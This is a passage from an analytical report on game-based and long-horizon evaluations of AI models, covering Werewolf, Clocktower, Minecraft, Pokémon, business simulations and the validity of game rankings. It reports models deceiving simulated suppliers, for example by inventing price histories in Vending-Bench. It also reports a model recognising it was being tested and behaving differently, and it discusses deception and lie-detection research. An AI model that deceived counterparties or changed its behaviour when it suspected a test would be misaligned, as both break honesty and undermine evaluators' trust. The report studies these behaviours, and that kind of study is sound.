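The plan sacrificed a player to gain trust that would be useful several turns later. The Baron mentioned the Undertaker before the accusation, so at least one evil player foresaw the confirmation. Sacrificing a teammate is a familiar tactic in these games, and a model could have learned it from people's advice, but it still had to adapt the tactic to the characters in this game.

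Patel also finds that current models remain limited in long-range strategy and reasoning. Another game may show one such limit, although Patel presents it as an example of clever play by the evil side. Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6, and the village had correctly identified the Demon. An evil player who could become the new Demon if the old one died supported executing the Demon, but proposed that if the game didn't end, the village should next execute the player claiming to be the Saint.

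He really was the Saint, whose execution would immediately lose the game for the good team. He agreed to the deal because he expected the Demon's death to end the game. A more careful player would have considered that someone might inherit the Demon's role and keep the game going.

### How Game Arena scored Werewolf

Patel's ratings compare whole teams. Game Arena puts different models in the same game, so a strong model can lose because of its teammates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated eight models, which played 31,472 games and were prompted to put their team's victory ahead of their own survival.

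A plain win rate would partly reflect which roles a model happened to get. It would also give most weight to village roles, which fill six of the eight seats. Suppose model X wins 70 per cent of its games on the village side and 40 per cent as a werewolf, while model Y wins 65 and 55 per cent. With roles assigned at random, both win 62.5 per cent overall, which hides Y's large advantage as a werewolf.

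The researchers therefore calculate a separate win rate v for each model in each role and use these in an imaginary contest. One player picks a model A, a second picks a model B, and a third picks a role r. The first player scores v(A, r) − v(B, r), the second scores the negative of that, and the third scores its absolute value. This rewards the third player for choosing roles that distinguish the models, such as werewolf in the example of X and Y.

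A computer then finds an equilibrium of this contest, in which the three choices may be correlated. It selects the equilibrium that spreads probability over as many models and roles as possible, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single role. A model's rating is its average advantage in win rate over the models and roles drawn from that equilibrium.

| Model | Rating (percentage points) | 95% range |
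|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.01 to +0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | −1.72 to −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | −1.98 to −0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | −4.33 to −3.01 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23 | −6.05 to −4.41 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 | −6.17 to −4.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | −7.93 to −5.63 |

Only about seven percentage points separate the first-ranked model from the last, partly because a single player has limited influence over a table of eight. In Patel's design, by contrast, a model's strengths and weaknesses affect every seat on its side. Mixed tables therefore need far more games. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues drew samples of only 1,000 games, the pairwise results contained about two cycles on average, compared with none in the full set.

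The results for each role can also help locate a model's weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had trouble sharing private information without attracting suspicion.

### When the rules favour one side

If the good team usually wins, a model may look honest and perceptive just because it played that side more often. An evaluator can change the rules to make the sides more equal. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules:

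| Rules | Village wins |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.4% |
| Doctor can't protect itself | 72.4% |
| Also, ties eliminate nobody and the order of speaking and voting is fixed | 60.6% |
| Also, the order rotates and the Doctor can't protect the same player two nights running | 56.7% |

The researchers wanted to stop a simple winning strategy, in which the Seer reveals itself immediately and the Doctor protects it every night. But the largest fall came when they changed the rules on ties and speaking order, before they banned repeated protection. The last fall, of 3.9 points, could easily be due to chance. The balance may also differ for other models, since one that lies more convincingly than Gemini 3 Pro would win more often as a werewolf under the same rules.

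Having the models swap sides is a more reliable remedy. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes a separate Clocktower benchmark in which each match has two games with the same roles, and the models switch teams for the second. The two games have also shared a random seed since April, according to Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026). By May 2026, the good team had won 60 per cent of 1,322 games on Clocktower Radio, so a model's win rate on each side needs to be compared with that side's average.

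| Model | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 54% | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 42% | 31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% | 30 |
| All games | 60% | 40% | – |

GPT-5.5 won more often as good than as evil, but it beat the average by about the same amount on both sides (13 and 14 points). Its results therefore don't suggest that it is better at catching liars than at lying. DeepSeek V3.2 was close to average on the evil side and very weak on the good side. These results come from small samples against different opponents, and the top model's rating has a margin of error of 105 points.

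The two Clocktower benchmarks also rank some models differently. GPT-5.4 scored about 150 points below Claude Opus 4.6 in Patel's and Blanco's figures, but 42 points above it on Clocktower Radio, where GPT-5.4 ran at a low reasoning setting. Chance may explain part of this difference, and so may the harness. Clocktower Radio makes models compress the history of the game into a short memory and consider several possible explanations of the evidence. Requiring several explanations substantially improved play, so a model's score partly reflects how much it needs this help.

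### Credit within a team

A villager can be right about a werewolf and still lose the vote, so evaluators have tried to measure individual play by how long players in important roles survive, or how often players vote for someone on the other side. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated several such measures and found that they hardly distinguished the models. Survival rates for important roles were near 50 per cent for most models. Scores for successful voting were close to the maximum for all of them, because players tend to agree on a target before they vote.

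These measures can also penalise good play. The Baron in Patel's game would score poorly for survival, although his death helped his team win.

A better method is to measure how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another. If teams with model A in a certain role win 50 per cent of their games, and otherwise identical teams with model B win 55 per cent, replacing A with B raises the win rate by 5 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over all the teams they observed. On average, Gemini 3 Pro raised the win rate whichever model it replaced and whichever role it took. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benefit depended on the role and on the model it replaced.

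Substitution requires a lot of data. When the researchers tried to rank pairs of models as partners, 48 per cent of the possible comparisons between pairs had no results, and the ranking was inconclusive. Invalid moves can also distort credit, as in MindGames' Secret Mafia, where agents gained when other players made them.

### Teams of copies

Patel's design avoids having to divide credit, because every player on a side is the same model. But copies of a model may coordinate unusually well, as in Game Arena's Coin Game. When the Baron proposed his own execution, for example, the Demon may have accepted partly because it would have made the same proposal.

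Teammates who behave alike can also reveal that they are a team. In one game Foaster describes, two werewolves played by Grok 4 defended each other whenever anyone questioned them, and were the only players who voted for one of them as mayor. The villagers, all played by Qwen3, noticed that the two were acting together and eliminated both.

Mixed tables like Game Arena's reduce this problem. An evaluator could measure it by having a model play the evil side against the same good team, first with a copy of itself and then with a different model of similar strength. The drop in win rate would measure how much the model's success depends on a partner that thinks the same way.

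### From good stories to rates

The Baron's sacrifice shows that Astra can carry out such a plan, but not how often it tries or how often the plan works. Someone who reads hundreds of games and picks out the best will find impressive play even if most attempts fail. To measure these rates, an evaluator has to define the tactic in advance, find every attempt, and count the failures too. This is possible for Patel's benchmark because, according to Blanco, its website offers 538 games with every player's reasoning.

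Clocktower Radio counts 61 executions of the Saint in its 1,322 games, or 4.6 per cent of all games. Not every game has a Saint, so the rate of this mistake must be higher in the games that do.

Foaster's benchmark measures persuasion more directly by recording, in some games, how each player intends to vote before and after every daytime message. If three players switch to a werewolf's target after it speaks, an evaluator can count those switches even if the players later change their minds. Players may also have switched for other reasons, so the counts are most useful as averages over many messages.

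### Ability and tendency to deceive

Lying is part of these games, and models are prompted to win, so a model that deceives the village as a werewolf is doing its assigned task. A win therefore shows that a model can deceive under these conditions, but not that it tends to deceive people who expect the truth.

One reply is that a risk assessment has to cover ability in any case. A model that can't keep a false story going for three rounds of questions is unlikely to sustain a conspiracy at work, whatever its inclinations. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025), a thesis on the game Secret Hitler, calls measuring deceptive potential critical for AI safety. Google similarly presents Werewolf as a way to test models' ability to deceive without real-world stakes.

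This reply is sound, but it requires measuring deception, not just winning. Patel's overall ratings combine play on the good and evil sides. Blanco reports that OpenAI's models gained their advantage mainly on the good side, where they were more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that they were almost equal to Anthropic's models at lying. Most of Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 may therefore come from being harder to fool. A risk assessment should use the evil-side results and treat low scores with caution, because a model that is unwilling to lie may lose as a werewolf.

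Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Among Us* that games also elicit more natural deception than tests that script a lie or pressure a model into one, because the player can choose when and how to deceive. They tested 18 models in a text version of the video game Among Us. Models trained by reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. They also used statements from the games to test lie detectors. Probes trained on separate examples of a model pretending to be dishonest could rank a deceptive statement above an honest one more than 95 per cent of the time.

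Measuring a model's tendency to lie requires tasks that it can do honestly and in which nobody has asked it to lie. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examines false statements by AI agents and separates deliberate lies from mistakes. Models have sometimes written in their reasoning that they intended to lie and then done so, but Tekofsky describes this as rare.

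## Testing plans that run over hundreds or thousands of steps

The Baron's sacrifice in Blood on the Clocktower succeeded within a few turns, but running a business or finishing a large video game can take thousands of actions. Over that many steps, small errors add up, the history of the task becomes too long for a model to read at once, and a player may learn only much later whether an early choice was good.

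### How errors compound

Suppose a player gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the attempt. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. A player who is right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps and almost no chance of completing 10,000.

In most tasks, though, a player can repair some errors. If the player repairs a share r of them, the chance of success becomes [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ.

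| Steps done correctly | Errors repaired | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | none | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | none | 0.004% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The player in the last row makes ten times as many errors as the player in the first row but is more than twice as likely to finish, so recovering from errors can matter as much as accuracy.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that repairs use no resources, which is often false. In Pokémon battles, Karten and colleagues saw weaker models "panic" after a small mistake, making further mistakes and losing battles they could still have won. In a timed test, every repair uses up time.

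Memory is another source of error. In the war game that Kim and colleagues used, the model regularly merges a log of recent events into a long-term summary, and the harness then clears the log. If the summary leaves out an enemy base, the model may have no way to recall it. If the summary contains a mistake, the model may rely on that mistake for the rest of the game.

Late feedback makes errors hard to trace. A shop that runs out of money in October may have failed because of a bad contract signed in March. The evaluator has the same difficulty as the player, because a long game produces only one final result.

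### Recovering from mistakes in Minecraft

To finish Minecraft, players start with nothing and have to make tools, collect rare items in a dangerous second world, find an underground stronghold and defeat the Ender Dragon. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave this goal to four agents in October 2026. The agents controlled their characters by writing programs with an existing open-source library. They coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory, and nobody assigned them roles or gave them a plan.

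The team won on Easy difficulty after 27 hours and 14 minutes. It wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, about once every 2.7 minutes. If one death had ended the attempt, the team would have had almost no chance. It reached the dragon's world after 13.5 hours, then took another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. This is strong evidence that agents can recover from hundreds of failures and still pursue the same goal, but a single run doesn't show how often they would succeed.

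Another agent recovered more slowly. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but turned to farming potatoes after an exploding monster killed it. Farming isn't necessarily a mistake, since a player needs food before trying again. An evaluator would have to check whether the model still had a plan and was farming to support it.

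### Pokémon against the clock

Models had played through long Pokémon games before Karten and colleagues set up a standard test. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps. But these runs used different games, harnesses and measures, so nobody could tell which model had done better.

In the speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge, published in March 2026, the goal is to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as quickly as possible. The route has 15 milestones and requires exploring, backtracking and fighting. The model receives the screen and a few facts about its team, such as health, but the harness doesn't list the items it holds or the positions of moving obstacles. The game keeps running while the model generates its next action.

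The organisers ran five models on the same harness. A central agent keeps a plan of the route and calls on helper agents to handle battles, solve puzzles and check whether an objective is complete. The harness also has a tool for finding paths across the map, and it condenses the history when it gets too long.

| Player | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Competition winner, trained by reinforcement learning | 0:40 |
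| Average human players | 1:22 |
| Best competition entry using only a language model and harness | 1:29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash on the organisers' harness | about 2:24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models on average, but took about 1.8 times as long as an average person. Without a harness, models made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue loops.

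Harnesses designed for programming, such as Claude Code and Codex, were not enough either. Models using them lost track of how much of the game they had completed, although the same models could finish with the organisers' harness. The result therefore measures a model together with a large amount of support, including a path-finding tool that does some of the planning. The best entry that used only a language model and a harness was nearly as fast as an average person, so even in 2025 language models could beat the organisers' time of 2:24.

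The winning team, Heatz, used a language model mainly for preparation. The model split the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. Neural networks then learned to imitate the scripts and improved on them by trial and error. Only six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached the end.

Time also depends on how well an agent plans and how quickly it responds. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. In the competition, the team Deepest came fifth by time but used the fewest actions, 649 compared with Heatz's 1,608. The number of actions is the better measure of how well an agent chose its route.

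### Learning hidden rules over several attempts

Much has been written about Pokémon and Minecraft, so a model can start either game with a good idea of what to do. *Learn2Play Bench*, released in October 2026, removes most of this advantage by hiding the rules of its 20 new text games. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while working hard doesn't help. An agent plays each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and has to use what it learned in earlier attempts. The researchers repeat the whole series three times, each time with an empty memory.

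The *peak* is an agent's best score in a series. The *learning gain* is its average score in the last few attempts minus its average in the first few. Each average covers two attempts in a five-attempt game and three in a ten-attempt game. An agent that scores 20, 30, 40, 70 and 60 has a peak of 70 and a learning gain of 65 − 25 = 40.

| Player | Harness | Peak | Average | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
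| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best person in each game | – | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
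| Best five people in each game | – | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

All three harnesses let a model use files and run programs. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its peak by 17 points, more than the gap between the first- and sixth-ranked models on OpenCode.

People reached the highest peak scores, but the comparison favours them. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and the researchers picked the best record from each game, whereas a model's score is an average over three series. The human result shows that higher peak scores are possible, but not that a typical person learns better than the best models. The leading models also had higher average scores than the best human players, so they played well more consistently.

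The researchers also compared ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next, using simpler harnesses:

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 peak | Kimi K3 gain | Opus 5 peak | Opus 5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier attempts | 63.3 | +16.9 | 60.9 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons (Reflexion) | 61.6 | +14.8 | 64.8 | +11.6 |
| A revised prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | 62.4 | +1.8 | 66.1 | +9.4 |
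| Nothing | 54.7 | +0.3 | 53.4 | −5.1 |

Agents that kept nothing didn't improve, so the gains in the other rows probably come from experience. The −5.1 also suggests how far chance can move a result. Kimi K3 did best with the full record, but Opus 5 reached higher peaks with lessons or a revised prompt, so raw records only sometimes beat summaries.

A raw record has the advantage of keeping the evidence. In the game Gemforge, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, EvoTest with Opus 5 added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. With the full record, the agent could have seen that the rule rested on a single failure. But a full record grows with every step, and the harness drops the oldest attempts when the record no longer fits. The advantage of a raw record may therefore disappear in tasks much longer than these.

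Players of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of visual grid games from the ARC Prize Foundation, also aren't told the rules. They have to work out even the goal by trial and error, according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. One of the benchmark's makers explained in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that a single question and answer can't test planning or exploration. The makers planned about 100 games and intended to try them on people first, to make sure that people could solve them. An agent can still fail because it misreads the picture, a problem that *Learn2Play Bench* avoids by using text.

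### An hour to write a StarCraft program

In some long tasks, the model prepares a strategy and a program carries it out. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models one hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a real-time war game. Each model started with a program that could only gather resources, and could test its work in practice games and read reports on them. Its entry was whatever program it had when the hour ended, so a model that broke its program in the last minute could lose an hour's progress.

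Each model did this five times. Every finished program then played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents, for a total of 1,170 games per model. Ten of the opponents were competitive programs written by people, and three were simple demonstration programs.

GPT-6 Astra came first in the October 2026 results. GPT-6.1 Sol came second at just over a tenth of Astra's cost, and Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each won between 37 and 39 per cent of their games. But Astra won only 7 per cent of games against the three strongest human-written programs, or about 19 of 270. McPheeters acknowledges that the one-hour limit is part of the reason. A model given a week might do much better.

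The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their own programs were still losing. This fits the idea that difficult practice reveals weaknesses, but there are only nine models, and those that program better may also choose harder opponents. Fable 5.1 practised almost entirely against weaker programs and still scored 37. An evaluator could test whether harder practice raises scores by assigning practice opponents at random.

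The same model can also do much better in one hour than in another. Argon's best and worst programs were 18 percentage points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Opus 5.5. With only one run of each model, Argon could easily have finished well ahead of Opus 5.5 or well behind it.

### Running a business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether a model can run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, moves it to the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and the model's score is its bank balance at the end.

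By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428. Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, less than Claude Opus 5 ($11,182) but more than Claude Opus 5.5 ($9,235).

The most successful models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and found good prices, either by bargaining or by changing suppliers. Opus 5.5 earned less on average than the older Opus 5, but each average comes from only five or six runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

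In a competitive version, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games with an average of $10,530, and all three models earned less than they had alone. All three also deceived suppliers, and Opus 5.5, for example, invented price histories. The final balance includes money earned through deception, so an evaluator who cares how a model does business also has to read the emails.

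新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. The model recognised the test and remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Whether or not its suspicion caused the small orders, a model that has read about a test doesn't always do better at it, and may not act as it would in a real shop.

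Real customers were harder to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses of their own design. Each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
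| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first of the three models because it spent the least, and a model that did nothing would have ranked higher still. New businesses often spend money before they earn any, so 77 hours is too short to show whether a plan would have worked, and ranking by profit over that period favors models that spend little.

### Hundreds of turns against several opponents

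A vending machine's owner can do well by repeating a sound routine, but in a long strategy game rivals also grow and may attack. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 307 eight-player games of Civilization V, where players develop a civilisation over hundreds of turns and can win through conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. The language model chose which type of victory to pursue, which technologies to develop and how much weight to give aims such as expansion, while the game's built-in AI moved the units.

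Each game has only one winner, so counting wins would require a great many games. The researchers instead trained a neural network to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game at each turn. They averaged these estimates, giving more weight to later turns, and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. The game's own score was a poor substitute because it mostly failed to predict victories by means other than conquest.

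The estimates are useful but imperfect. In about a quarter of the games, the player with the best average estimate did not win, so the researchers corrected the standings to put the winner first. The order of the top ten was the same without the correction.

| Player | Rating with the standard report | Rating with summarised briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |
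| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |
| Built-in AI | 1500 | – |
| Mostly random strategy | 1339 | – |

No model consistently beat the built-in AI, although several came close. These models date from early 2026 or before, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. In the second column, a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, summarised the details of the game for the main model. Kimi and Qwen did better with the summaries, and Sonnet did much worse. However, Sonnet played fewer games because of the cost, so its ratings may not have settled. As in *Learn2Play Bench*, whether a summary helps depends on the model that reads it.

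Most models changed the kind of victory they were pursuing between two and six times a game, usually when their estimated chance of winning was low. The researchers call this pattern mainly reactive. But with eight players, the average chance of winning is 12.5 per cent, so even changes at random moments would mostly happen when the chance was low. A fairer test would compare each model's estimates when it changed course with its estimates at other times.

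Other players also make shorter matches harder for models. In Kim and colleagues' war game, models had particular difficulty when they had to work with allies or face several opponents, while people still succeeded.

### Telling the failures apart

A low score after thousands of steps doesn't show what went wrong. Evaluators can use the record of the run to help distinguish four common failures, then check their explanation with a second run.

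| Failure | What to look for in the record | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The model acts against something it saw earlier | Restore the missing fact and see whether the choice changes |
| Settling too early | The model repeats a method that works and stops trying others | Tell it that a higher score is possible |
| Poor exploration | The model's trials are few or teach it little | Reveal the hidden rules and see how far the score rises |
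| Weak planning | The model states the relevant rule, then blocks a later step | Provide all the rules at the start and see whether the mistake remains |

Models playing Pokémon in programming harnesses showed signs of forgetting, as their statements about their progress didn't match the game. To find the cause, an evaluator would compare the full history with the condensed version that the model received. If the condensed version is missing the fact that the model got wrong, the harness lost it, and otherwise the model failed to use it.

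After several failures in the game Gemforge, an Opus 5 agent decided too early that more valuable gems were impossible to make, and it kept making the ones it knew. *Learn2Play Bench* reports that agents settled too early more than successful human players did. The similarity between one attempt and the next was 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for the best three people in each game. After a worse attempt, these people set a new personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents. The researchers had selected these people for their high peak scores, which makes new personal bests more likely and weakens the second comparison.

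A model that explores poorly, unlike one that settles, may never find a method that works. In the game Poisoner, players learn a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts or refuses. One GPT-5 Mini agent ignored his responses and kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu, while Kimi K3 used each response to decide which property of the food to test next. Other weak models changed several things at once, so the king's response didn't show which change had mattered. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* (2026) suggests that exploration is the main obstacle for agents in its difficult building tasks. That is a hypothesis about models from March 2026, and Minecraft wouldn't test it well because so many of its recipes are already known.

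The clearest case of weak planning comes from Haunted Inn, where the player gives each guest a room and has to avoid certain taboos. An Opus 5 agent already knew all the taboos it needed and stated them correctly, but it gave each guest the first room that seemed safe, which left a later guest without one. For example, if the first guest can safely take room A or room B and the second can take only room A, putting the first guest in room A leaves the second with no safe room. On its next attempt, the agent reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. It could make this correction only because the test allowed another attempt.

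## Whether game rankings predict results on other tasks

An agent that learns to reserve rooms in Haunted Inn may or may not be better at filling a real hotel. The *predictive validity* of a game score is how well it forecasts performance on something outside the game. People who treat game scores as forecasts may be making any of three claims:

- **Correlation:** models that score higher in games also tend to score higher on other tests.
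- **Added information:** game scores improve a prediction even for someone who already knows how capable each model is in general.
- **Forecasting work:** game scores predict how well models will do real jobs, such as fixing software or running a shop.

Correlation is the easiest link to establish between game rankings and results on other tasks, because models that do well on one task tend to do well on nearly all others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the differences in scores. The first is roughly general ability, and scores on 131 of the 133 benchmarks tended to rise with it. The second reflects which kinds of task a model is relatively good at, with coding and long documents towards one end, and web search and competition mathematics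 towards the other.

A game score that reflected only general ability would correlate with scores on almost every other test. The correlation would be useful to someone who had no other scores, but it would not be a reason to run the games when other scores exist.

### Forecasts for unfamiliar games

The best evidence that game rankings predict results on other tasks comes from Shadarevian and colleagues, who recorded their forecasts in advance. They drew ten new betting games from their generator and predicted each model's strength in them from its results on the original 50. Ten models then played 440 matches. The rank correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.96 (95 per cent range 0.84 to 0.99). The predicted differences were also about the right size, since a predicted gap of one chip in a particular game corresponded to an actual gap of 0.81 chips on average.

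Games from the same generator have a lot in common, so this result mainly shows that the ranking is repeatable. The researchers therefore tried games that were less similar. In ten card games without betting, players drafted cards, played them for their effects and scored sets. The rank correlation with the 50-game ranking was 0.83 (0.65 to 0.95), again over 440 matches. They also built six games outside the betting-game generator:

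| New game | What players do | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret objectives, steal and guard cards, then make accusations | 0.88 |
| Declare Race | Choose when to end the game, with bluffs and challenges | 0.84 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate a contract covering four issues | 0.82 |
| Board game | Move pieces on a hexagonal map that they see only in part | 0.79 |
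| Market | Compete to sell products over repeated rounds | 0.78 |
| Market Salad | Draft cards while avoiding a poisonous rank | 0.66 |
| All six pooled | – | 0.95 |

Each game had only 30 or 36 pairs of matches, so a model played about six or seven pairs in each. Some of the disagreement in single games is therefore due to luck, and pooling the games reduces its effect. But models also have real strengths and weaknesses in particular games. Claude Fable 5.1 came first of ten in the board game and third in the market, but sixth to eighth in the three card games. It was fifth of these ten models in the 50-game ranking, which doesn't show this difference.

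Shadarevian and colleagues also checked whether the ranking measures familiarity with poker. If it did, the ranking should reappear most clearly in the games most similar to Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two small versions of poker. Once they accounted for the games' five measured properties, similarity to poker made no detectable difference to how clearly the ranking reappeared.

The ranking also predicted how well models did against strategy programs, a different kind of opponent. Each extra chip of tournament rating was associated with about 1.1 extra chips of winnings when the programs were disclosed and about 0.9 when they were hidden, though the range for hidden programs was wide (0.24 to 1.58).

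All these games are still similar, since they are short text games for two players and run on the same software. In bargaining, the 50-game ranking had a rank correlation of 0.82 with a model's own earnings, but only 0.54 with the total value that the two negotiators created. The ranking therefore predicts which model will claim more of a deal better than it predicts which will find a deal that benefits both sides.

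### How weak models raise the agreement

A correlation near 1 may come mostly from the gap between strong and weak models. Suppose four strong models and four weak ones take two tests, and every strong model beats every weak one on both. Within each group of four, the second test puts the models in exactly the opposite order to the first:

| Test | Order of the strong models | Order of the weak models |
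|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| Second | D, C, B, A | H, G, F, E |

The rank correlation over all eight models is 0.52, although the two tests rank every pair of similar models in opposite order. Either test is therefore reliable for choosing between A and H, but not between A and B.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in the card-game results. Recalculating the agreement from the published strengths, with only the five highest-rated models that played each set, gives much lower figures:

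| New games | All ten models | Five strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Ten games without betting | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Six other games, pooled | 0.95 | 0.70 |

With five models, a rank correlation of 0.70 or more occurs by chance about one time in nine. The five models' ratings on the original 50 games are so close that luck alone could change their order, and a second test can't reproduce differences that the first didn't measure reliably. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the ranking is useless at the top.

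One very weak model can also make strength look more general than it is. Shadarevian and colleagues divided the variation in strength into a part that is consistent across games for each model and a part that is specific to each combination of model and game. With all 12 models, the game-specific part was about a third as large as the consistent part. Without Llama 3.3 70B, it was about two-thirds as large, with a very wide range (0.14 to 1.31). Evaluators should report the agreement both with and without the weakest models, because the models that buyers compare are usually close in strength.

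### Taking general ability into account

Whether games add information is a question about models of equal general ability. If two models do equally well on other tests, does the one that plays better also do better on the new task? A *partial correlation* measures this. It is the correlation that remains between two scores after removing what a third score predicts about each of them:

r(game, task | general) = [r(game, task) − r(game, general) × r(task, general)] / √{[1 − r(game, general)²] × [1 − r(task, general)²]}.

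Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between game and task scores, 0.8 between game scores and general ability, and 0.9 between task scores and general ability. The partial correlation is then

(0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9) / √(0.36 × 0.19) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

Most of the 0.8 correlation between game scores and task scores comes from general ability. General ability alone would explain 81 per cent of the variation in task scores, and adding game scores would raise this to about 83 per cent. An evaluator would need about 83 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement that small (a partial correlation of 0.31), and few game tests include even half that many.

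For their measure of general ability, Shadarevian and colleagues used LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Before looking up any of its scores, they fixed a test on the three new games that all ten models had finished by then. With LMArena held constant, the partial rank correlation between the 50-game ranking and strength in the three games was 0.98 (0.76 to 1.00). They later repeated the calculation with all six games. Over these ten models, the 50-game ranking and the new-game ranking each had a rank correlation of 0.72 with LMArena, so the partial correlation is

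(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.90.

The 95 per cent range is 0.34 to 1.00, which excludes zero but includes values much lower than 0.90. The result is good evidence that the card games predict play in the new games better than LMArena does.

The partial correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of games, controlling for LMArena, is much weaker evidence for a separate strategic ability, because LMArena may be a poor measure of general ability. If general ability were the only ability, and it had a correlation of 0.975 with each set of games but only 0.74 with LMArena, the two sets would correlate at 0.975² = 0.95 with each other and at 0.975 × 0.74 = 0.72 with LMArena. The partial correlation would then be 0.90, as observed, even with no separate strategic ability.

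LMArena is an especially doubtful control for the strongest models. Among the top five, it ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra last, the reverse of their places in the 50-game ranking. For these five models, its rank correlation with strength in the six new games is −0.60, compared with 0.70 for the 50-game ranking. Voters may reward qualities that matter little in a card game, such as a pleasant style, although the leaderboard adjusts for some features of style.

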